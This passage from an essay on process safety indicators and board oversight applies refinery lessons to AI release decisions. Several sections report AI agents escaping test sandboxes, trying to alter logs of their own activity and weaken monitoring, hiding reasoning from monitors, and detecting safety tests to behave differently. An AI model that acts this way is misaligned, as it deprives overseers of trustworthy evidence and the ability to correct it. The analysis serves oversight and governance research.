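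Late tests matter because an alarm can break without anyone noticing until the next test. Engineers use a simple approximation for this:

chance that an alarm is broken ≈ yearly failure rate × years between tests ÷ 2

If 8% of alarms fail each year and staff test each one yearly, about 4% will be broken at any time. Extending the interval between tests by a month raises this share only to about 4.3%, which helps explain why a supervisor can postpone a test and see no effect. A two-year interval raises the share to about 8%.

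HSE advises managers to compare the two kinds of indicator. If staff do all the tests and repairs on time but alarms keep failing, the maintenance probably isn't working. If tests are late but few alarms fail, HSE suggests that the company may be measuring the wrong activity. That second conclusion could be dangerous, because a site that skips half its tests will find roughly half as many faults, so its lagging indicator will improve. Managers can avoid this by tracking the share of tested alarms that fail, rather than the number.

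### The four tiers of API 754

HSE's method gives each site its own indicators, which makes sites hard to compare. The American refining industry wanted common definitions, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of AIChE, published a first set in 2007. According to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, these became the basis of *Recommended Practice 754*, a standard that the American Petroleum Institute (API) released in 2010, five years after the Texas City explosion. The standard, now in its third edition (2021), sorts indicators into four tiers.

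| Tier | What companies count | Example at a petrol tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | Burning petrol injures a worker badly enough to miss work |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Burning petrol injures a worker, who needs medical treatment but no time off |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The level passes its safe limit and the automatic valve stops the flow |
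| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of management systems | Staff complete 90% of alarm tests on time |

API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting across the country, and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each facility. The events in the top two tiers are unplanned or uncontrolled releases of any material from a process, including materials that are neither toxic nor flammable. In a presentation on the standard, Keim explains that such a release counts if it harms people, affects the community, damages equipment or exceeds a set quantity. Companies report these events as a rate:

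process safety event rate = events × 200,000 ÷ total hours worked

A refinery with 1,000 full-time workers and three events in a year has a rate of 0.3. This rate is calculated like the injury rate and shares some of its weaknesses. With only three events, luck alone could change the rate a lot the next year. If the refinery brings in 500 contractors for a year to build an office, its rate falls to 0.2 even though it has just as many leaks.

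A simple rate also counts a spill just over the reporting limit the same as an explosion that kills 15 people. The third edition requires companies to weight events by severity, which had been optional, according to a status summary by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

### Whether the labels matter

A failed alarm test is hard to classify as a leading or lagging indicator. It is lagging because the failure has already happened, but it is also leading because it reveals a faulty barrier before anyone gets hurt. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found three different ways of distinguishing leading from lagging indicators in HSE's guide alone.

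| Measure | HSE's written definition | Most of HSE's examples | Inputs versus outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm tests done on time | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

He thought the Baker Panel had also confused matters by criticizing BP for relying on lagging indicators. BP's mistake was to rely on measures of personal safety. The Panel's preferred indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries, was lagging too.

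Hopkins concluded that the labels "leading" and "lagging" matter little as long as a measure shows how well the barriers are working. He recommended first checking whether failures in use happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. If they do, reducing that rate should be the priority. If they don't, managers should look for earlier signs of trouble, going back only as far as necessary to find something they can count. For example, thousands of miners were then dying each year in Chinese coal mines. If the mines had doubled their safety audits without reducing deaths, nobody should have concluded that the mines were safer.

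The conference paper *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* similarly defends lagging measures, arguing that a near miss is already the unwanted result of a failed barrier and that there is always something to learn from it.

Hopkins's argument is convincing for plants that have plenty of small failures to count. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to release a model unlike any it has released before. There may be no failures in use yet, and the first could be severe. The company then has to rely on tests of its safeguards and records of whether staff did the safety work. Hopkins would rank these indicators lower but accept them where nothing better exists.

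### Do leading indicators predict accidents?

The evidence that process safety indicators predict incidents is much weaker than AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016) suggested when it described a good set of indicators as engineers' "crystal ball".

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied 62 sites belonging to a large manufacturer. In a 2007 survey, 7,728 employees rated their agreement with twelve statements about process safety. The study compared each site's average answers with its records of releases, fires and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after.

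Sites where employees thought housekeeping was good had fewer small fires the following year. The correlation was −0.44, so the answers accounted for about 19% of the variation in small fires between sites. Sites where employees said staff corrected safety problems promptly also had fewer small fires. But only five of the study's 144 correlations between survey answers and later incidents were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% level. All five were in the expected direction and came from the same two statements, so they may reflect something real, but they are weak evidence that safety surveys in general predict accidents.

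The answers were also about as closely related to earlier incidents as to later ones. The survey may therefore have identified sites that had more incidents every year. Such a survey would help a company decide where to send inspectors, but it wouldn't show a manager that a site was getting worse.

One of the twelve statements was that operators had the power to act when safety devices failed, including by shutting equipment down. Agreement with it was almost unrelated to incidents. Payne and colleagues suggested that sites may have been too similar on this point for any effect to show, but that is doubtful because answers to this statement varied between sites as much as answers to any other. The result fits what happened on Claymore and the Deepwater Horizon, where people had stop-work authority and didn't use it. It could also mean that the authority matters mainly in severe events, which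 the study couldn't examine because incidents with more than $150,000 in property damage were too rare.

*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) examined an outcome closer to a disaster, since oil and gas leaks can start major fires offshore. It compared a survey of 2,188 people at one oil and gas company with the number of leaks on 28 of the company's offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks over the next twelve months. This is encouraging, though the sample was small and came from a single company.

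Both studies measured opinions, so they can't show whether late alarm tests predict leaks. The case for counting late tests depends mostly on engineering, because people know how an alarm prevents an overflow and that a broken alarm can't. People understand less about how a particular safety test or filter prevents an AI disaster, so there is less reason to assume that running more of them makes a model safer.

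CCPS runs a workshop that teaches companies to check their own Tier 3 and 4 indicators for "leading value". Checking is sensible, but a single company has too few disasters to check against, so it must use smaller releases. This seems reasonable for leaks, because large and small leaks often have the same causes.

### When a measure becomes a target

Once a bonus or a launch depends on an indicator, people have a reason to improve the number in whatever way is easiest. Hopkins calls this managing the measure instead of managing safety. He thought counts of safety work were especially vulnerable, because managers can increase the quantity by reducing the quality. For example, a manager judged on how many people complete a course can shorten it, and may believe the shorter course is good enough. It is harder to understate how often equipment fails without being dishonest.

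Late inspections are easy to reclassify. Suppose 200 alarm tests are due and 20 are late, so 10% are overdue. A manager then approves extensions for 15 of them, perhaps with a plausible reason for each. Only five tests, or 2.5%, now count as overdue, but the same 20 alarms remain untested. Reporting the extensions separately would reveal this, as would reporting the time since each alarm was last tested. HSE's example for equipment changes similarly tracks the share authorized before work began. A fall in that share can show that staff are rushing.

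Near misses are even easier to hide, because nobody was hurt and often only a few people know. A target to reduce the number reported discourages reporting, and a target to increase it encourages trivial reports. A plant would learn more by tracking how many reported near misses it investigated and whether the repairs worked.

Texas City shows that a safety measure tied to bonuses can improve while a plant remains dangerous. According to Hopkins, half of the bonus for most of its workforce depended on cost cutting and only 10% on safety, measured by injuries. In 2004 the injury rate improved so much that BP made an extra payment to the whole site. Three people died there that year, two in process accidents, but the injury rate did not include deaths. Hopkins still wanted process safety to count toward managers' pay, provided each manager's goals covered things that manager controlled. A personnel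 manager can't do much about gas leaks, for instance, but can make sure safety-critical jobs are fully staffed.

### A set of indicators for one AI release

Suppose an AI company plans to launch a model on March 1 and has set aside 30 working days to test it for severe risks. The table below applies HSE's approach to the decision. The stopping conditions are examples, not established standards, and the company would have to set them before testing began.

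| Measure | Who could falsify it, and how | What would stop the release | Do companies publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual testing time as a share of planned time | The launch manager, by shortening the plan first | Any planned severe-risk test left unfinished on the final model | Not routinely; outside testers sometimes give their own time |
| Overdue safeguards | Engineers, by moving unfinished work to a post-launch list | Any overdue safeguard against severe harm | Apparently not |
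| Exceptions to the safety framework | Executives, by rewriting the rule | Any exception approved afterwards, or by someone responsible for the launch | Partly; Anthropic has disclosed some missed requirements |
| Share of agent activity monitored | The monitoring team, by leaving some agents out of the total | Any unmonitored agent that has internet access or reduced safeguards | Partly; OpenAI has described its coverage |
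| Time to answer a safety objection | Managers, by sending an empty reply | Any objection about severe harm without a reasoned written answer | Apparently not |
| Near misses | Researchers, by calling an escape normal test behaviour | Any near miss that nobody has explained and fixed | Partly; OpenAI publishes some |
| Serious incidents | Executives or lawyers, by defining "serious" narrowly | Any unresolved cause that could affect this model | Partly; laws require some reports to governments |

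Testing time alone is a poor measure. Finishing in 18 days is harmless if automation saved the time, but not if training ran late and staff cut elicitation to keep the launch date. The company should also record which planned tests staff completed and how many hours specialists spent investigating the model's failures.

The median time to answer objections can hide the delay that matters most. If managers answer nineteen minor objections within a day and leave one about severe harm for six weeks, the median is still no more than a day. The longest wait is more informative. A record of objections and answers would have shown when and how OpenAI's executives answered the two employees who warned them about poor monitoring. But it would also discourage some employees from objecting in writing if they expected executives to blame them for a delay.

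Monitoring percentages are similarly misleading. A company that monitored 98% of a million hours of agent activity would leave 20,000 hours unmonitored. If those hours included its tests of hacking ability, it could miss most of the danger. OpenAI's monitors didn't cover the tests in which its agents reached Hugging Face.

A high count of near misses may mean only that staff are good at noticing them, so the table sets no limit on the number. Instead, the release stops if any near miss is unexplained. It also helps to agree beforehand on what counts as a near miss. In a test of hacking ability, an agent that finds a way around a restriction may be doing what it was asked, but one that contacts a computer outside the test should count whatever its instructions were.

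Most of these conditions allow no failures, a standard HSE permits for critical work. Large projects always have unfinished tasks, so this standard could make a release impractical, and staff would then be tempted to reclassify the tasks. The conditions are workable only if the company limits them to severe harm and asks someone outside the launch team to check a sample of the records. A company that met every condition could still have a dangerous model, because most of the indicators measure whether people did the safety work. The company also needs to know whether the safeguards stop skilled attackers and how much misbehaviour its monitors catch.

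### What companies must report

Governments now require reports of some AI incidents. As passed in 2025, SB 53, the California law that requires frontier safety frameworks, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, if either kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it. The Hugging Face attack injured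 nobody, so the developer could have argued that only the deception category might apply, and perhaps not even that. By comparison, a large enough release can be an API Tier 1 event even if it hurts nobody.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. They want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they note that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

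The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as to someone's health. The cybersecurity category seems to fit the recent attacks better than California's definition, although lawyers disagree about whether Europe's rules cover tests of unreleased models.

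These rules mostly concern events like those in API's top tiers. AI developers and refineries can both keep many near misses to themselves. But refineries count serious events the same way, while one AI company's "incident" may be another's routine test result. Without a common definition, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI should have published the incidents that California says it left out.

An AI version of the event rate would also need a suitable denominator. Suppose a company has four serious incidents in 10 million hours of agent activity one year and twelve in 60 million hours the next. Its rate has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 per million hours, but the number of incidents has tripled. Refineries don't increase their working hours sixfold in a year, so they can usually treat a falling rate as an improvement. An AI company would have to publish both the rate and the number of incidents.

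In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and said that before resuming them it would tighten internet access, monitor the tests as they ran, and reconsider their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reported that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Announcing the conditions in advance made them harder to lower later. Making such a commitment is easier for a government institute with no customers waiting for a product, but companies could do the same.

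### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Monitoring is one of the most important barriers described above, and AISI has found that it is getting weaker. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working.

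*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable as it tested models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same results for a wider audience.

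One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested managed only problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. When AISI had models try to escape a weak simulated sandbox, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

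These tests show what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide things in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning. The monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. But AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

OpenAI's research suggests why it might continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect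 the two together to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Some of the work that makes an AI model more valuable also weakens a safety barrier. In a refinery, a tank's level gauge wears out, but making better petrol doesn't make it less accurate. Production pressure can therefore reduce safety at an AI company even if it spends as much on monitoring as before and nobody skips safety work.

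The usual indicator is the published share of agent activity that a company monitors, which could rise while the barrier weakens. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity and its monitors catch 80% of the misbehaviour they cover. If misbehaviour is spread evenly, the company catches 72% of the total. A year later it monitors everything, but newer models are harder to read and the monitors catch only 60%. Hopkins's distinction between doing a test and passing it applies here, because the share monitored doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitors catch. A company can measure that by secretly planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many its monitors find, much as a technician tests an alarm by raising the float.

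Models could also falsify the records used to measure their safety. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to alter logs of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained readable in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

### Models that recognize tests

Even a model that doesn't alter its records can make a test misleading if it notices that it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged similar behavior in its newer models.

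The effect on a test result could be large. If a model recognizes a share *a* of its tests, the misbehaviour rate that testers observe is

observed rate = *a* × (rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model recognizes 96% of tests and always behaves well in those. If testers see misbehaviour in 0.2% of all runs, the rate in the runs it doesn't recognize is 5% (0.2% ÷ 0.04), twenty-five times higher. This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, and may behave the same way even if it does. Some models might also identify real work as a possible test, which would make their behaviour in tests more representative.

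A pressure gauge gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present, but the people who maintain it may well act differently, so regulators make surprise visits. AI testers can do something similar by making tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or odd responses from tools can show a model that it is being tested. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour when staff use it for real work. A large gap would be a strong reason to delay a release. A small gap would be reassuring only if the monitors could reliably catch misbehaviour during that work, and OpenAI has found that agents write down less of their reasoning when told they are being monitored.

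## How boards oversee process safety

Evidence that barriers are failing is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. When managers are under pressure to keep producing, that may have to be the board of directors, which oversees the executives on behalf of shareholders. Most directors of a large company are non-executives, who have other jobs, meet several times a year and may never have worked in a refinery. They appoint and pay the executives who manage the hazard, and can set limits on what those executives may do, demand information from them, and commission independent checks on that information.

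BP had some version of all these arrangements before its Texas City refinery exploded in March 2005, so it is a good case for studying how they fail.

### Pay, limits and audits at BP

Directors choose the chief executive, but people several levels below decide whether to postpone an alarm test. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), consultants who studied the Texas City refinery shortly before the explosion had never seen so many changes of leadership in so short a time. The refinery had five managers between 2001 and 2003. The consultants also found that managers were more willing to save money on maintenance because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch."

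Pay can influence such choices. Until 2003, the bonus formula at the Texas City refinery included how many process safety actions, such as repairs requested by auditors, staff completed on time. The refinery then dropped this measure, and the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The actual decline may have been smaller, because people who earn a bonus for completing actions may mark unfinished ones as complete.

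BP's board set two safety limits for its chief executive. One barred him from permitting anything "without taking into account the effect on long-term shareholder value" of its health, safety and environmental consequences. He could comply by considering the consequences, judging them small and going ahead. The other prohibited unsafe conditions, which every refinery has to some degree. If the board had instead limited the share of overdue alarm tests, directors could have checked whether he complied.

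BP's audits did find problems. The Baker Panel cites a 2003 audit at the Whiting refinery that found 534 critical alarm components and 100 relief valves overdue for testing. By mid-2005, BP's refining business had 2,378 open safety actions, and almost a third were overdue. BP's internal auditors reported that August that site leaders seemed to face few consequences for leaving actions unfinished. The Panel wanted BP to use outside auditors at times, but outside auditors would have made little difference if nobody had to fix the problems they found.

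### What BP's directors knew

BP's board left most safety oversight to its Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, which received an annual report from management. The table below draws on the Baker Panel's excerpts from these reports.

| Year covered | Warning | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Process safety is one of three key risks | Deaths fell by 38% |
| 2001 | Failure of process equipment "remains a high risk issue" | Safety performance was in the industry's top quarter |
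| 2002 | No division had completed every action from its own accident investigations | Injuries that kept people off work became 20% less frequent |
| 2003 | A fire at Texas City reflected longstanding process safety failings | Injuries became 16% less frequent |
| 2004 | There was no material improvement in "widespread tolerance" of rule-breaking | Injuries became 6% less frequent |
| 2005 | Staff were not tracking and completing actions adequately | Apart from Texas City, performance matched the earlier trend of improvement |

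The directors on this committee therefore knew that process safety was a serious risk and that executives were proposing ways to reduce it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that safety reports to executives and the board left out all three of Texas City's major accidents in 2004. But the committee's report for 2003 mentioned the fire there in early 2004, so the directors heard about at least one of them. The two investigations may have described different documents.

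In the report for 2002, executives promised to monitor overdue inspections and leaks. The committee's later reports discussed neither. A director with no engineering training could have noticed this by comparing one year's report with the next. The Baker Panel never met the board and saw only parts of some of the committee's minutes, so it couldn't establish whether any director had asked about this.

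The report for 2003 instead said that major incidents from equipment and process failures had fallen from 63 to 37 across the company. The Panel objected that process accidents are too infrequent for yearly comparisons to be useful, but luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The bigger problem was that the total covered all of BP, so it could hide increases at individual sites. Leaks at Texas City rose by almost a quarter that year.

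### How bad news lost its force

Each refinery manager at BP wrote an annual safety report. Staff in the refining division combined these reports into one, the refining and marketing division combined that with others, and group staff summarized the result for the board's committee. By the second step, the report no longer showed separate figures for each refinery, so directors couldn't see from the summary that one refinery was much worse than the rest.

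Warnings also changed as they moved up the company. In August 2004, Texas City's process safety manager told colleagues that the refinery had caused over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year. In October, the refinery's leaders showed the head of refining and marketing pictures of workers who had died. Two of the year's three major accidents were process accidents, but the leaders mostly blamed workers for breaking rules and tolerating risk. This suggested that the remedy was discipline, which costs much less than replacing equipment.

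Some warnings reached senior executives with little softening. In February 2005, the refinery's managers told two senior refining executives that employees were worried about budget cuts, the condition of the plant and production pressure. BP's refining leaders had asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager had won back less than half of it. According to BP's head of safety for refining, executives considered intervening further but didn't because injury rates had improved. On March 15, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months."

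The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the budget cuts on decisions at "the highest levels" of BP. Its evidence on the 2005 cut points to the refining executives but doesn't show that directors knew about it.

Carolyn Merritt, the agency's chair, said BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" information on process safety (Claims Journal, 2007). Better reporting would help directors who never saw the warnings, but not executives who saw them and were reassured by the injury rate.

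A simple calculation shows why a board might want its own source of information. Suppose a warning has to pass through four levels of management, and each level passes it on at full strength 80% of the time. The chance that it reaches the board intact is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Now suppose an inspector who reports directly to the board would discover the same problem half the time. If the two routes fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

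1 − (0.59 × 0.5) ≈ 70%

The benefit shrinks if the inspector relies on figures from the same managers.

### A director with expertise and an independent monitor

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that none of BP's directors had a background in refinery operations or process safety. It recommended that BP appoint a non-executive director with both and put that person on the safety committee. According to the agency's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, BP agreed with the recommendation's intent but instead added several directors with relevant backgrounds and hired a refinery safety expert to advise the committee. The agency accepted this as an adequate alternative in May 2016, nine years after making the recommendation.

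An expert director would probably have asked better questions, such as why the figures on leaks had disappeared. But other directors might have deferred to the expert and asked fewer questions. The agency also gave broader, less practical advice, urging the boards of oil and chemical companies to "examine every detail of their process safety programs" (the U.S. Chemical Safety Board announcement of its findings). Directors who meet a few times a year can't do that, and if they tried, they could easily miss the few details that matter.

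The Baker Panel recommended that BP's board engage an independent monitor for at least five years. The monitor would report annually on whether BP was carrying out the Panel's recommendations, and the board would publish the reports. BP (2007) announced in May that it had chosen Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive and one of the Panel's eleven members. Wilson reported to the chair of the board's safety committee, so his findings didn't have to pass through management. He knew the refineries well, but he was also judging how closely BP had followed advice he had helped write.

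Wilson's annual reports generally described both progress and unfinished work, but regulators were harsher. In October 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed $87.4 million in fines, alleging that BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as it agreed to in 2005 and had committed hundreds of new violations. BP contested the allegations but paid $50.6 million the next year to settle part of the case. A monitor who reports directly to the board can therefore give directors better information without ensuring that managers finish the repairs.

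Wilson was almost three years into his term when the Deepwater Horizon exploded, but he had no role in overseeing BP's offshore wells because his remit covered only its five American refineries. BP's chief executive, John Browne, had said in January 2007 that the company would apply the Panel's recommendations to its operations worldwide, according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007). But BP arranged an independent check on only a small part of the company, because the Panel's charter covered only the five refineries.

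A wider remit might have helped somewhat. A monitor examining BP's drilling could have discovered that crews had no written procedure for interpreting the pressure test, or that engineers were changing well designs without a formal risk analysis. But an annual report could hardly have influenced decisions the crew made within a few hours, and Wilson had no power to stop work.

BP's figures also gave its directors little reason to worry. BP's *Sustainability Review 2010* shows that leaks across the company fell from 658 in 2008 to 537 in 2009, partly because hours worked fell by 11%. Leaks fell again to 418 in 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Like the 2003 incident total, this count could fall while one operation became more dangerous.

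After the disaster, BP created a safety department independent of its operating businesses and placed specialists with the power to intervene alongside the businesses' managers. This arrangement is closer to what Woods recommended to NASA than a monitor who reports once a year. BP also appointed Frank Bowman, the retired admiral from the Baker Panel, to its board. He had much of the experience that investigators had found missing from the board in 2007.

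### Guidance for boards

Britain's main guidance for boards on process safety followed another disaster. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London after its gauge stuck and its separate high-level switch failed. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. Industry, unions and regulators then formed the Process Safety Leadership Group, which published a set of principles in 2009.

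The group wanted boards to take responsibility for process safety. At least one director should be "fully conversant" with the subject and able to explain how the board's decisions would affect it. The group also wanted companies to monitor leading and lagging indicators, involve their workers, learn from accidents elsewhere and publish their results. If a company's board sits outside Britain, its most senior British managers take on these duties. This is practical, but those managers may have little influence over a budget set abroad.

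The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* in 2012 for chief executives, directors and other senior leaders. Its advice covers five areas:

- **Leadership and culture:** Leaders keep process safety on the agenda and encourage people to bring them bad news.
- **Risk awareness:** They understand what could go wrong and treat a major accident as a credible threat to the business.
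- **Information:** They get data on whether safety systems are working.
- **Competence:** They make sure that the organization has the skills to manage its hazards.
- **Action:** They set plans, provide the money and follow up.

The OECD thinks process safety should get as much attention as finance and investment. To judge the company's profits, directors have common accounting rules and an outside auditor who answers to them, as well as the chief executive's account. Process safety has some common definitions, such as API's four tiers, but no equivalent to the annual financial audit.

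BP's board would have met part of this guidance before 2005. It had a committee that discussed safety, and management's reports named process safety as a major risk. The board would have fallen short on expertise, indicators and follow-up. The British principles are easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company publishes its results and whether a director has the right background. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether executives really welcome bad news. Both sets of guidance are voluntary.

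### Whether committees and expert directors help

There is little direct evidence that safety committees or expert directors prevent industrial disasters. Explosions are too rare for researchers to compare companies with and without such committees. Companies also often create these committees after an accident, so a simple comparison could make the committees look harmful.

The best evidence comes from hospitals, where deaths are common enough to compare rates between institutions. Joanna Jiang and colleagues (2012) found that American hospitals whose boards had a committee on quality of care had lower death rates for six common conditions. But well-run hospitals may be more likely to set up such a committee and to treat patients well, so the study doesn't show that the committees saved lives. Boards overseeing explosion risks also lack the regular feedback that hospitals get from their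 patients' outcomes.

Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein (2010) surveyed the chairs of American hospital boards and compared their answers with the hospitals' measured quality. At the low-performing hospitals, 58% of chairs thought their hospital was better than average, and none thought it was worse. This resembles BP's false confidence in its process safety and suggests that boards can be badly misinformed even when good comparative data exist.

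Boeing's experience shows that a board safety committee isn't enough to prevent serious manufacturing errors. The board created one in 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. More than four years later, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. We can't tell from one failure whether the committee had reduced the risk.

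### What Delaware law requires

Most large American companies, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts largely determine their directors' legal duties. Under a standard from the 1996 case *Caremark*, directors can be liable for a failure of oversight if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on important risks, or if they had a system but consciously ignored its warnings. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

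*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims somewhat easier to bring. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, laid off over a third of its workers and needed an emergency investment. A shareholder sued the directors, relying partly on the minutes of board meetings.

According to a shareholder's complaint against the directors of Blue Bell, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received test results showing listeria in the factories, but the board's minutes contained only good news on food safety. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed government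 food safety rules and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court held that neither amounted to a system for the board itself to monitor food safety.

In 2021, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that before the first 737 MAX crash, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and directors had no regular process for discussing it. Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but the judge thought a board needed more than what executives chose to report. She also found it plausible that directors had ignored a warning by treating the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

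The directors of both companies settled before trial, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. The judges had decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the cases to proceed, so no court found that the directors had broken their duty. Boeing's insurers paid its settlement, about 1% of the more than $20 billion the crisis cost the company. The agreement also required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

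Directors who have some oversight system in place are much harder to sue. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity but allegedly hadn't reported to the full board about it for more than two years. The judge called this subpar but did not think it showed bad faith.

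BP's directors would probably have won a lawsuit under Delaware's rules, which didn't apply to them because BP is an English company. Their committee received a yearly safety report that listed warnings and what executives planned to do about them. A board can therefore satisfy much of the legal test while knowing too little to prevent an explosion. The test also gives directors a reason to put safety on the agenda and record the discussion in the minutes, whether or not they learn anything from it.

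The law also leaves out most of the people a disaster harms. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company to compensate it for its own losses. In the earlier example, where the company would bear only 5% of a disaster's cost, even a perfectly enforced duty would cover only that 5%. Victims have to bring their own claims, usually against the company rather than its directors.

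## How boards and outside auditors oversee AI companies

BP's directors could have demanded better information about their refineries, but they mostly relied on what managers sent them. Directors of AI companies face the same problem and have less time, because a company may decide whether to release a model within days of testing it. Whether directors can stop a dangerous release depends on who appoints them, what they know, whether they have the authority to block it, and who can overrule them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each created an unusual body to protect safety from commercial pressure, but the two bodies work differently.

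### OpenAI's 2023 board

In November 2023, a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI. On November 17, four of them removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned four days after his removal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

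In a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, Helen Toner, one of the four, said the directors learned from Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT. She said that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't judge whether those processes worked. Fortune (2026) reported that, at the trial of a lawsuit Elon Musk brought and lost, former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

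A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. This doesn't necessarily contradict Toner, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive says about safety have a safety problem even if no particular product worries them.

The power to dismiss the chief executive is the strongest that most boards have. OpenAI's board used it in 2023, but employees and investors, who had no vote, forced the board to reverse its decision. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. But the directors had given the staff almost no explanation, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a release and published the failed test behind its decision.

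### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee could delay a release until it had resolved its safety concerns. The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

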